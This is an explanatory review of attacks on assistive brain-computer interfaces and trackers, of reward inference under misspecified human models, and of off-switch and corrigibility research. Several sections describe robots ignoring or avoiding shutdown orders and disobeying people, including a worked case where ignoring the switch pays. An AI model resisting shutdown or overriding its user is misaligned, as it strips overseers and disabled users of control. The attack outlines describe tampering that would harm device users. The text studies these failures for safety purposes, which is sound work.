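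Some attacks are easier than fooling a decoder. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe how a criminal could block a prosthesis's control signals and demand a ransom to restore them. They expect wearable devices to become the most common targets because more people will own them, and they conclude that security research lags well behind the devices' abilities. They also note that even unnamed brain and muscle recordings can identify the person they came from. A leaked collection could therefore help an attacker find a particular user's recordings, which the speller attack required.

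### Defences and their limits

Schroder and colleagues recommend encrypting data, limiting network connections, checking software updates for tampering, and using separate logins for viewing data and for changing settings. These measures would make it harder to steal a user's recordings or alter signals in transit. They wouldn't stop radio interference at the electrodes, because the signal would already be wrong before it was encrypted. A check on updates can confirm that a gaze model came from its manufacturer, but not that the manufacturer trained it on clean data. Partly for this reason, Bagley and colleagues recommend several layers of defence.

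Another approach is to make the decoder itself harder to fool. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging small changes and teaches the decoder to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the decoder with settings $\theta$, $x$ is a recording, $y$ is the right answer and $L$ measures the error. The inner step searches for the change $\delta$, of size $\varepsilon$ or less, that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that error. *SAFE* (2026), a paper on training brain-signal decoders while protecting users' privacy, describes a version that first aligns the brain recordings. This improved accuracy on both normal and altered signals. Another version adds a detector for suspicious inputs.

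In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) found that a small decoder network they designed withstood attacks better than three standard EEG models on two datasets. But Zhang and colleagues warned in 2020 that defences that withstand one set of attacks may still fail against a stronger one.

An assistant can also protect itself by allowing for the possibility of an attack. In the earlier cup-and-bottle example, an honest tracker that records a look at the cup supports odds of 0.74 to 0.26 that the person wants it. Suppose the assistant also allows a probability $q$ that someone is making the tracker record "cup" every time. After $n$ separate looks, all recorded as looks at the cup, its probability for the cup should be

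$$P(\text{cup}) = \frac{(1-q)\,0.74^{n} + q}{(1-q)\,(0.74^{n} + 0.26^{n}) + 2q}$$

With $q$ at 1%, this is 95% after five looks, but it falls to 85% after ten and 55% after 20. People glance elsewhere and trackers make mistakes even when no one has tampered with them, so 20 identical records are more likely to come from tampering than from a strong wish for a cup. After 20 looks, an assistant that ignored the possibility of tampering would be almost certain that the person wanted the cup.

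This defence has a gap, because an attacker who let some of the user's real glances through would produce a more believable record. The assistant would do better to confirm the request through a channel that doesn't depend on the tracker, such as a switch the person can press. Someone whose speller is their only way to communicate may not have such a channel.

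## How far a small error about a person distorts the inferred goal

The attacks on brain-computer spellers worked even though the altered recordings looked almost normal. An assistive agent could have a similar problem without an attacker, because its assumptions about people are always slightly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that psychology and machine learning can make models of human behaviour more accurate but never perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) asks whether a slightly wrong model at least gives a slightly wrong reward function. If it doesn't, learning what people want by watching them looks hopeless.

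### Measuring the two errors

Suppose one or more numbers, $\theta$, describe what the person wants, such as how much more they value a cup than a pill bottle. The robot records $n$ actions and picks the value that makes them most probable under its human model $\tilde\pi$:

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)$$

The true value, $\theta^*$, is what the same calculation would give with the person's real behaviour, $\pi^*$, in place of the model. The error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$. This definition excludes errors caused by too little data.

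For the error in the human model, Hong and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s;\theta)\, \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s;\theta)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s;\theta)}$$

The divergence is zero when the model is exactly right, and it grows quickly when people often do things that the model predicts will be rare. If a person reaches for the cup 90% of the time and the bottle otherwise, a model that predicts 80% for the cup has a divergence of 0.04. A model that predicts 99% has a divergence of 0.14, because the person reaches for the bottle ten times as often as predicted.

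Two measures summarise the divergence, which can vary from one situation to another. The worst-case divergence is the largest value for any situation and any $\theta$. The average divergence covers only the situations the person gets into, given what they really want.

### How a tiny model error can ruin the inference

The negative theorem concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a joystick. Take any task of this kind, any human model, any record of actions and any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small. There is then a possible person for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones and for whom

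$$D_{\text{worst}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) < \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad \|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 > \frac{1}{2}\,\sup_{\theta,\theta'} \|\theta - \theta'\|^2$$

Even when the model is almost perfect everywhere, the squared error can be at least a quarter of the largest possible, which is still very large. The stated bound of more than half is slightly too strong, because the proof guarantees only a quarter in general. For example, if $\theta$ runs from 0 to 1 and the robot infers 0.5, the truth is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error cannot exceed a quarter of the maximum.

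To construct such a person, Hong and colleagues start with someone who behaves exactly as the model predicts. They then pick a $\theta^*$ far from the robot's estimate and change how someone who wanted $\theta^*$ would behave. This person strongly favours a tiny window around each recorded action and otherwise behaves as predicted. The recorded actions are then very good evidence for $\theta^*$, but the robot's model doesn't include the windows, so its estimate doesn't change. Narrower windows contain less of the person's behaviour, so the divergence can be made arbitrarily small.

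In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and people with a higher $\theta$ prefer higher numbers. But a person with $\theta$ below 0.001 is also a billion times more likely than the robot's model predicts to pick a number in a tiny window around 1. When such a person picks 1, the robot infers that $\theta$ is near 1, although it is actually near 0.

If that window is a millionth of a billionth wide, the person picks a number inside it less than once in a million tries, so a robot would almost never see the data that mislead it. The recorded action is "most likely" only in the sense that no other point has a higher probability density. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice. It is much more contrived than the failures RIGID found, which a simulated body could produce. The trick also fails when the person has only a few possible actions, because making one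 of them much more likely would noticeably raise the divergence.

### When a small error stays small

The positive theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity. For a single number $\theta$, it requires

$$\frac{d^2}{d\theta^2}\, \log \pi(a \mid s;\theta) \le -c$$

for some $c > 0$, every action and every situation. If you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against $\theta$, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as $c$ demands. It can then have only one peak. Hong and colleagues require this of both the real behaviour and the model, and conclude that

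$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side averages over the records the person might produce, so one-in-a-million records hardly matter. The right side uses the average divergence.

Suppose a person points at the spot on a table where they want a cup. Their pointing scatters with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres and lands, on average, 2 centimetres too far left. The robot's model includes the scatter but not the bias. The divergence is $2^2/(2 \times 3^2) = 0.22$ and $c$ is $1/3^2$, so the squared error is at most $18 \times 0.22 = 4$. The robot can therefore be off by at most 2 centimetres, and after many attempts it is off by exactly that amount.

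The reason for the limit is simple when there is plenty of data. The robot's estimate fits the data at least as well as the truth does. If the robot's model is nearly correct, the truth can't fit much worse, because the average shortfall is at most the divergence. Log-concavity means that the truth would fit much worse if it were far from the estimate, so the two must be close. Only the robot's own model has to be log-concave, and a designer can check that.

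The limit can still be loose. Suppose a noisily rational person chooses between two objects, and $\theta$, the difference in value they place on the two, lies between −3 and 3. Someone with a strong preference behaves almost the same whether $\theta$ is 2.8 or 3, so $c$ is only 0.045. A divergence of 0.04 then guarantees only that the estimate is within about 1.3 of the true value.

### Chocolate, vanilla and a route with two prizes

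Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity with a choice between ice cream flavors. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. More generally, once an action starts to become less attractive as $\theta$ rises, it must not become more attractive again.

The paper also gives a simple case that breaks this rule. A person stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and going up is worth $\theta$ or $10 - \theta$, whichever is larger. Going up is the best move if $\theta$ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. A robot that sees the person go up cannot tell a $\theta$ of 1 from a $\theta$ of 9, since the move is worth 9 in both cases. The same could easily happen in a kitchen when someone opens a cupboard that holds both tea and coffee. The person may badly want either one, and a small error in the human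 model could switch the robot's guess from one to the other.

### Tests with simulated and real people

The researchers then tested whether realistic biases cause large errors. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a closer one worth 1. Lava lay along the way, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The robot had to infer the value of the distant goal from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. It assumed the person was noisily rational, but the simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. As the bias grew, the error in the inferred value rose gradually.

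The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 recorded observations. Some simulated players misjudged how much the engines accelerated the craft, and others were still learning the game.

For the last experiment, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one program to imitate all ten players, then gave the robot a series of models ranging from near-perfect play to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the robot located the pad.

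This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Every intermediate model was a mixture of perfect play and the correct human model, whereas researchers trying to improve a human model don't know the correct one and can easily move away from it. The robot also had to infer only one number.

The formulas are less reassuring than the experiments. The paper proves that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the person's error about how their actions work, but the constant of proportionality is 75,000 with the grid worlds' settings. If the person underestimates the chance of a slip by one percentage point, the proven limit on the divergence is 1,500, which is too high to be useful.

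### What counts as a small error in a reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They call log-concavity "rather opaque" and point out that many reward functions usually fit the data equally well. They also object to using squared distance to compare reward functions. If one reward function gives tea 0.01 and coffee −0.01, and another does the reverse, the two are very close but rank the drinks in opposite order. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a large distance but doesn't change what the person wants.

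The distance between two reward functions can be measured by comparing how they rank all possible ways of behaving. It is 0 if the rankings match and 1 if they are opposite, and most unrelated pairs score about 0.5. By this measure, an arbitrarily small change in observed behaviour can provably come close to reversing the inferred reward. This is true of any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the noisily rational model.

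Their example about impatience shows where such errors come from. Suppose a person can go to a destination directly or stop somewhere on the way, and the robot assumes that a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay. Adding 900 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the next step doesn't change the behaviour the robot predicts, because the delayed loss is worth −900. If rewards really lose 11% per step for this person, the delayed loss is worth only −890, and the stop becomes 10 points more attractive. The robot therefore cannot distinguish two reward functions under which this person might take different routes.

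Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the rate of impatience, however small, allows mistakes of this kind, but Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence from the same error is limited. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data, while Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones with huge bonuses and penalties that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true function isn't ruled out too. A robot that chooses among five objects on a table is probably closer to the case Hong and colleagues describe. Skalse and Abate's result is a greater concern for a robot that learns a flexible reward function from scratch.

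A wrong value for $\beta$, the person's reliability, is a common error, but Skalse and Abate (2022) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it leaves the inferred ranking intact. Their proof assumes that the robot knows the person's behaviour exactly. With only a few observations, a wrong $\beta$ still makes the robot too confident or too hesitant.

### Wrongly assuming noisy rationality

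Real people may depart more than slightly from the noisily rational model. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A robot that treated these people as noisily rational sometimes did worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

In one example, a short-sighted person notices only the nearer of two rewards and goes to it. The robot assumes that the person considered both and concludes that the nearer reward is worth nearly as much as the farther one. More observations of the same habit would only strengthen this false belief.

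In many cases, the remedy worked as long as the robot knew the type of bias, even if it was wrong about the degree. A correctly modelled bias could even help the robot infer the goal. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, watching a driver who planned only three steps ahead removed half of the robot's uncertainty, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing, because that driver behaved much the same whatever they wanted.

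In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) said that considering several possible reward functions protects an agent from reading too much into accidental correlations, but not from systematically biased feedback.

### Options the person never had

A robot can understand how people choose and still be wrong about which options they were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

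This mistake can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose someone who wants to avoid lava can only choose between crossing five squares of it and crossing six, and chooses five. The robot wrongly believes the options were zero, two and five. If each square changes the score by one point and $\beta$ is 1, the robot considers it 160 times as likely that the person likes lava as that they dislike it. If it had known the real options, it would have considered dislike 2.7 times as likely as liking. Similarly, a kitchen robot could infer that a wheelchair user prefers the chipped cup they always take, when the good ones are on a high shelf they can't reach.

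Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot's list of the person's options included one better than any the person really had. When the list also included all of the person's real options, the mistake reduced reward by an average of 0.23 points. When it left some of them out, the average loss was 2.06 points and the largest was 24.7. In most runs the mistake didn't change what the robot did, so a few large losses account for much of that average. The researchers suggest making the list too long rather than too short, and having the robot check with the person when a choice looks odd.

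### Means mistaken for ends

An agent can behave badly even when the reward it infers is close to the truth. Hong and colleagues bounded only the error in the inferred reward, because in some environments small differences in reward lead to large losses. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies a common way this happens.

In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is the reason, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that infers that she wants vegetables for their own sake will just cook more of them.

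An exercise programme, using some numbers from the paper, shows how bad the result can be. The exercise is unpleasant (−1) but brings relief (+20), after which the person has to rest for 15 steps on average. A full cycle takes 17 steps and earns 19 points, or about 1.1 per step. If the robot sees the person choose to exercise and wrongly credits the exercise itself with +1.5, it calculates that a full cycle earns 1.26 per step and exercising without a break earns 1.5. It therefore keeps the person exercising forever and never lets them reach the relief, so they lose a point at every step, which is the worst possible result.

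In the paper's terms, the robot learns a mixture of what a situation is worth in itself and what the person expects it to lead to. With these numbers, a weight of about 13% on the expectations is enough to cause the failure, and the necessary weight shrinks towards zero as the payoff becomes larger and rarer. The danger is greatest when the real payoff is hard to repeat but the step before it is easy to. Marklund and colleagues cite a program that learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top, because its learned reward was high there.

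More data may not help. Researchers have proved that if people judge single steps by where they lead, a standard learning method that ignores this will eventually learn people's expectations instead of their goals.

### What carries over to misread actions

All these results concern a robot that sees what the person does but misunderstands it, whereas a perception error changes the data the robot receives. A designer can treat the two alike by adding Suresh and Doshi's sensor layer to the human model, so that it predicts what the sensor will record. This is an interpretation of Hong and colleagues' theorems, since they don't discuss sensors. The theorems don't depend on a person having produced the actions, so they apply equally to a sensor's records. On this interpretation, a robot that trusts a faulty tracker has a wrong model of the tracker's records.

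The table applies this to someone who values a cup 2.2 points more than a pill bottle and therefore looks at the cup 90% of the time. The robot models the person correctly but assumes its tracker makes no errors. As before, the difference in value lies between −3 and 3.

| Tracker's error rate | Recorded looks at the cup | Difference inferred after many looks | Actual error | Largest error the theorem allows |
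|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.2 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

Occasional misreadings make the preference look weaker but don't reverse it. At high error rates, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, because the whole scale spans only 6 points.

The positive theorem carries over only if the model is still log-concave once the sensor is added, and it may not be. A tracker that errs 20% of the time will record a look at the cup at least 20% of the time, however much the person wants the bottle, so the log-probability curve flattens out instead of continuing to bend downwards. The limits in the table still hold because the robot's own model leaves out the tracker's errors and so remains log-concave. A robot that allows for those errors has a better model, but can't rely on this guarantee.

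The error rate must also be specific to the person and the device. If a tracker works well for most people but consistently misreads one user, its average divergence across users is small even though its divergence for that user is large.

If the robot must also estimate the situation in which each action took place, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) is more relevant. It studies agents whose beliefs about hidden states are inexact. With suitable settings, the resulting bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the error in those beliefs, so halving the bias means cutting the error to about a quarter.

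Robots can learn from unreliable records if the inference accounts for how unreliable the records are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) described a learner that treats a patrolling robot's real positions and actions as hidden and infers its behaviour partly from the sound of its movements. In the onion-sorting experiment, Suresh and Doshi estimated that the camera system was wrong about 30% of the time and built that into the inference. After 12 demonstrations, 23 of the 25 onions that the robot threw out were blemished, though it missed seven other blemished onions. The method they compared it with also allowed for camera errors, so the test doesn't show how much that allowance helped. In their simulations, the inferred reward still got worse as sensor noise rose, even though the robot had the correct noise level.

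The negative theorem becomes more realistic when someone tampers with the signal. An ordinary person is very unlikely to behave strangely at exactly the actions the robot records, but an attacker can choose which records to change. If the attacker interfered in only one session in a million, the average divergence would stay tiny and a test of the device would almost certainly find nothing wrong, but the robot could still infer the opposite of what the person wanted in that session.

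## When the misread signal is an order to stop

A person whose robot has inferred the wrong goal can still tell it to stop. This works if the robot recognises the order and acts on it, even if it doesn't understand what the person wants. But a robot that tries to maximise some benefit may have a reason to disobey, because it can't fetch coffee, for example, once it is off.

### The off-switch game

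*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to the person, $U$, may be positive or negative. Only the person knows $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Let $P$ be the expected gain from good actions, which is the chance that the action is good times its average benefit when it is. Let $N$ be the expected loss from bad ones. Acting at once is worth $P - N$. A rational person allows good actions and stops bad ones, so waiting is worth $P$. Compared with the robot's best alternative, waiting gains

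$$\Delta = P - \max(P - N,\; 0) = \min(P, N)$$

This is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Suppose it gives the action a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. Then $P$ is 9 and $N$ is 1, so acting at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9. The robot loses nothing by letting the person stop it, because the person stops it only when that helps.

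The result depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the person might answer wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that kept only a single best estimate never deferred to the person, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

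The result also depends on the person's judgement. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting for a fallible person is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person allows an action of value $U$, and $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that chance rises with $U$. $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person's answers don't depend on $U$, the first term is zero and the off switch is no more useful than shutting the robot down at random.

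Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. They add that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its reason to wait. But in the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

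### What misreading does to the game

The game assumes that the robot reads the person's answer correctly. A simple extension, offered here only as an illustration, removes that assumption. Suppose the robot reads "go on" as "stop" with probability $f$, and "stop" as "go on" with probability $m$. Waiting is now worth $(1-f)P - mN$, while acting regardless is still worth $P - N$. Waiting is better only if

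$$(1-m)\,N > f\,P$$

The left side is the harm that correctly read orders prevent, and the right side is the benefit lost to false ones. The table uses the earlier values, $P = 9$ and $N = 1$, with $m$ at 5%.

| Chance that "go on" is read as "stop" | Value of waiting | Value of acting regardless | Share of recorded "stops" that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.95 | 8 | 0% |
| 5% | 8.50 | 8 | 32% |
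| 10% | 8.05 | 8 | 49% |
| 15% | 7.60 | 8 | 59% |

The robot should defer when $f$ is 5% and ignore the switch when it is 15%, with a break-even point of about 10.6%. Above that point, a robot that ignores the switch has calculated correctly, but it will also ignore every real order to stop. The break-even point also depends on the stakes. If the loss from a bad action were 50 instead of 10, deferring would be worthwhile until $f$ reached about 53%.

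*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) had already derived the same comparison for a person who sometimes gives the wrong answer. There, $f$ is the chance that the person stops a good action and $m$ is the chance that they allow a bad one. The robot's calculation is therefore the same whether the person misjudges or the robot mishears. An adult with perfect judgement but slurred speech could end up with no more control than the toddler, even though all they need is a better microphone or a button.

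Repeating the order can help, unless the same slurred speech or tired muscle distorts every reading. If $f$ is 15% and the errors are independent, the agent would misread "go on" as "stop" twice in a row only about 2% of the time, so two readings of "stop" would justify stopping.

A robot can also be wrong about its own error rates. Suppose the loss from a bad action is 300, which makes $N$ equal to 30, and $f$ is 5%. The robot believes that it misses 5% of real orders to stop, so it values waiting at about 7. If it actually misses 40%, waiting is worth about −3.5, and it would do better to switch itself off. The robot asks permission every time, so it would pass a test of deference, but it carries on after 40% of real orders to stop because it misreads them as permission to continue. It also counts as aligned under the definition based on intent, because it is trying to do what the person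 wants. More uncertainty about the person's wishes wouldn't fix this, because the robot is overconfident about how accurately it reads orders.

### Obedience to people who make mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers orders of any kind. In each round of its game, a person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or chooses another based on what all the orders so far reveal about the person's preferences. If the robot's model of the person is right, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, but it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains over one that always obeys, although it also learns more slowly.

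In simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, a kitchen robot whose model covers speed and tidiness but not noise might treat an order to stop the blender as a mistake. Including irrelevant considerations was much safer than omitting relevant ones, since it made the robot more obedient and the robot still did better than one that always obeyed.

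Milli and colleagues propose a test for considerations missing from a robot's model of the person. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. If its model is right, it should nearly always choose the action the person ordered. If it chooses differently more often than that, it keeps obeying. They generally advise erring towards obedience until models of people improve.

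*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a perception error can defeat this test. Suppose the robot can't distinguish two actions, and the person always orders the better one. The robot records both as the same action, so its predictions of the person's orders look perfect. When the initial period ends, it performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore that order permanently. Checking predictions against the robot's own records can't reveal an error in how it makes those records.

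### A wrong model and a switch that always works

In Carey's main example, a robot has a 10% chance of a programming mistake that causes a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, it values an action at +54 when the action is worth −50. The person tells it to shut down, but the robot is sure the action is excellent and carries on. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the robot's average score by 2.5 points, which is more than it can gain in all the other cases, where it can get at most 2 points. The robot is uncertain about the person's preferences, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends, but it doesn't allow for an error in its reward function.

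If the robot has a built-in rule to shut down when told, the person can earn 0.9 points on average. They get 1 point when the robot works properly and nothing when it doesn't.

However, a robot that knows about the rule may avoid situations in which the person can give the order. A large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. A more precise adjustment gives it exactly as much reward as it expects to lose by shutting down. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding those situations leaves the robot slightly worse off, and fails if avoiding them brings even a tiny benefit, such as spare parts.

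### Many rounds and costly questions

The original game also ends after one decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) considers a game that lasts 100 rounds. If the person answers the robot's first proposal with "stop", the robot learns that the proposed action is bad, but it may have another to suggest. Shutting down would waste the remaining 99 rounds, so the robot stays on and proposes the other action.

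They solve this by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ordering a shutdown. Someone using an assistive arm needs the same distinction between "not that cup" and "switch off". But a recogniser with three commands has more pairs of commands that it can confuse.

Longer plans are also harder for people to judge. A person who wrongly rejects 10% of good plans gives the robot a reason to disregard some of their orders. Breaking plans into small steps makes them easier to judge but requires many more questions, and few people want a robot that asks before it picks up each mug. When asking carries a penalty, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if communication carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's preferences never defers, even to someone perfectly rational.

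Freedman and Gleave point out that most of these failures are fairly mild. Their disobedient robots tend to pause or look for more information, and seldom go ahead with the plan the person has just rejected. This may not hold for a robot that misreads the rejection.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The person in the off-switch game knows everything relevant, which is often unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives each side private information. In one example, a robot has written code to delete some files. The robot knows whether the code suits an older or a newer operating system, but only the person knows which one the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

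| Computer's system | Running older code | Running newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Older | +3 | −5 |
| Newer | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the person does best to say yes on the newer system and no on the older one, which earns 1 point on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the robot asks only about newer code and runs older code without asking. The gain comes from running older code on the older system, which is worth 3 points. The person would have stopped this because they can't tell which type of code the robot has written. So deferring isn't always best, even when the person is rational and the signal is perfect.

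Giving the person more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the system, the robot always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the robot does best by asking about one type of code and running the other immediately. Letting the robot and the person exchange limited messages can also make the robot defer less. But if the robot can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies.

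Garber and colleagues don't know how common such cases are in practice. They also caution that a score may not capture everything people care about, so a robot that scores higher by avoiding the off switch isn't necessarily doing what its user would want.

### Deference that rests on inferred values

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, doubts that uncertainty about values is a sound basis for deference. A robot that defers for this reason accepts correction because doing so serves the values it has inferred. If those values differ slightly from the person's, the two can become adversaries, and the robot will resist correction. Christiano expects the robot's model of the person to be somewhat wrong, and the theorems on reward errors show that a small mistake in such a model can sometimes lead to a large mistake about values.

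He would rather have a robot act on the person's short-term preferences, which include wanting it to turn off when they press the button. The robot doesn't need a very accurate model of the person to predict that they want this. He concedes that a robot that has learned to make such predictions can still fail in unfamiliar situations.

Freedman and Gleave defend the use of uncertainty in the discussion below their article. They agree that wrong models are a serious problem, citing a robot so sure its user loves vanilla ice cream that it dismisses a request for chocolate. They propose making the uncertainty accurate and extending it to the model of how people behave. They also doubt that strict deference is desirable, since it would mean constant requests for approval. A reader commenting on Christiano's post suggests treating the off button as a valuable sensor. Pressing it is strong evidence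 of a serious mistake, so even a robot that thinks the person tripped and hit it should become more cautious and ask what is wrong.

This reply works well for errors that the designer has thought to include, but less well for those nobody thought of, such as Carey's sign error. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent may not value learning, and that even one that does may still not learn people's actual preferences. A robot with poor hearing is an example of the second problem.

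### Corrigible assistance in one round

In their July 2026 paper, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac rely on ordinary actions instead of a switch. They want the person to be able to steer the robot to any goal with their next move. In the block-building example, the literal robot fails this test when its initial probability $b$ for shape A is below one third, because a block at the side raises that probability to at most $2b/(1+b)$, which is still less than half.

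The paper's robot models a person who knows how the literal robot would respond and chooses the block that gets the better response. It then interprets its real user's choice as if that person had made it. Such a person would prefer to put the block on top if they wanted shape B, so a block at the side is good evidence for A. If the modeled robot's reliability is 1 and the person's is 5, the paper's formulas raise the probability of A from 25% to about 86%, compared with 40% for the literal robot.

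The exact result requires each goal to have its own signals, with no overlap. The person and robot must also still be able to achieve the best possible outcome after signalling. The theorem assumes a perfectly rational person and a robot that knows the possible goals and sees the action correctly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac provide a quick program that checks whether a game qualifies. They tested the method by calculation on the block task, without real users.

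In the block task, mistaking one of the person's moves for the other would do no harm, because under the paper's payoffs the robot's best response to either move is to put its block at the side. In a task where the best responses differ, the same method could make the robot almost certain of the wrong goal after a single misread action.

### Should a robot interpret an order to stop?

The best argument for simply obeying is that people order a robot to stop when something has gone wrong, and the same problem may also affect the robot's judgement of the order. Carey's robot was most confident in the action that the person needed to stop. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown program, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot must also have no reason to disable it.

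Some researchers try to make agents accept shutdown without relying on inferred values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes directly rewarding an agent for deferring and for keeping its off switch available. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent with no preference between longer and shorter runs. Such an agent wouldn't need to be uncertain about its goals to accept a shutdown.

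The best argument for interpretation is that a robot can't obey an order without first deciding that someone has given one. It needs a recogniser to detect a spoken word or a muscle twitch, and a more sensitive recogniser usually produces more false stops. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists several requirements, including that an agent still do its job effectively when nobody is shutting it down. An arm that freezes at every tremor fails that requirement, and its user may have nobody else to hand them a drink.

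Stopping can also be dangerous. A powered knee that goes limp in mid-stride could make its wearer fall, and a robot that lets go while lifting someone from a chair could drop them. The machine has to work out how to stop safely, but it can do that without judging whether the person was right to give the order.

Pausing instead of stopping avoids much of the conflict. In the earlier illustration, a false stop lost the whole benefit of a good action. Suppose the robot instead pauses safely, checks with the person and resumes, so that a false stop loses only a tenth of the benefit. The right side of the inequality falls from $9f$ to $0.9f$, which is less than 0.95 however often the robot mishears "go on". The robot should then pause whenever it records an order to stop, even if most of those orders are false.

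Pausing to check works only if the check is more reliable than the original reading. A button would work for someone who can press one. If the person can communicate only through the signal the robot keeps misreading, the check could fail in the same way. Pausing also doesn't help with orders the robot never recognises.
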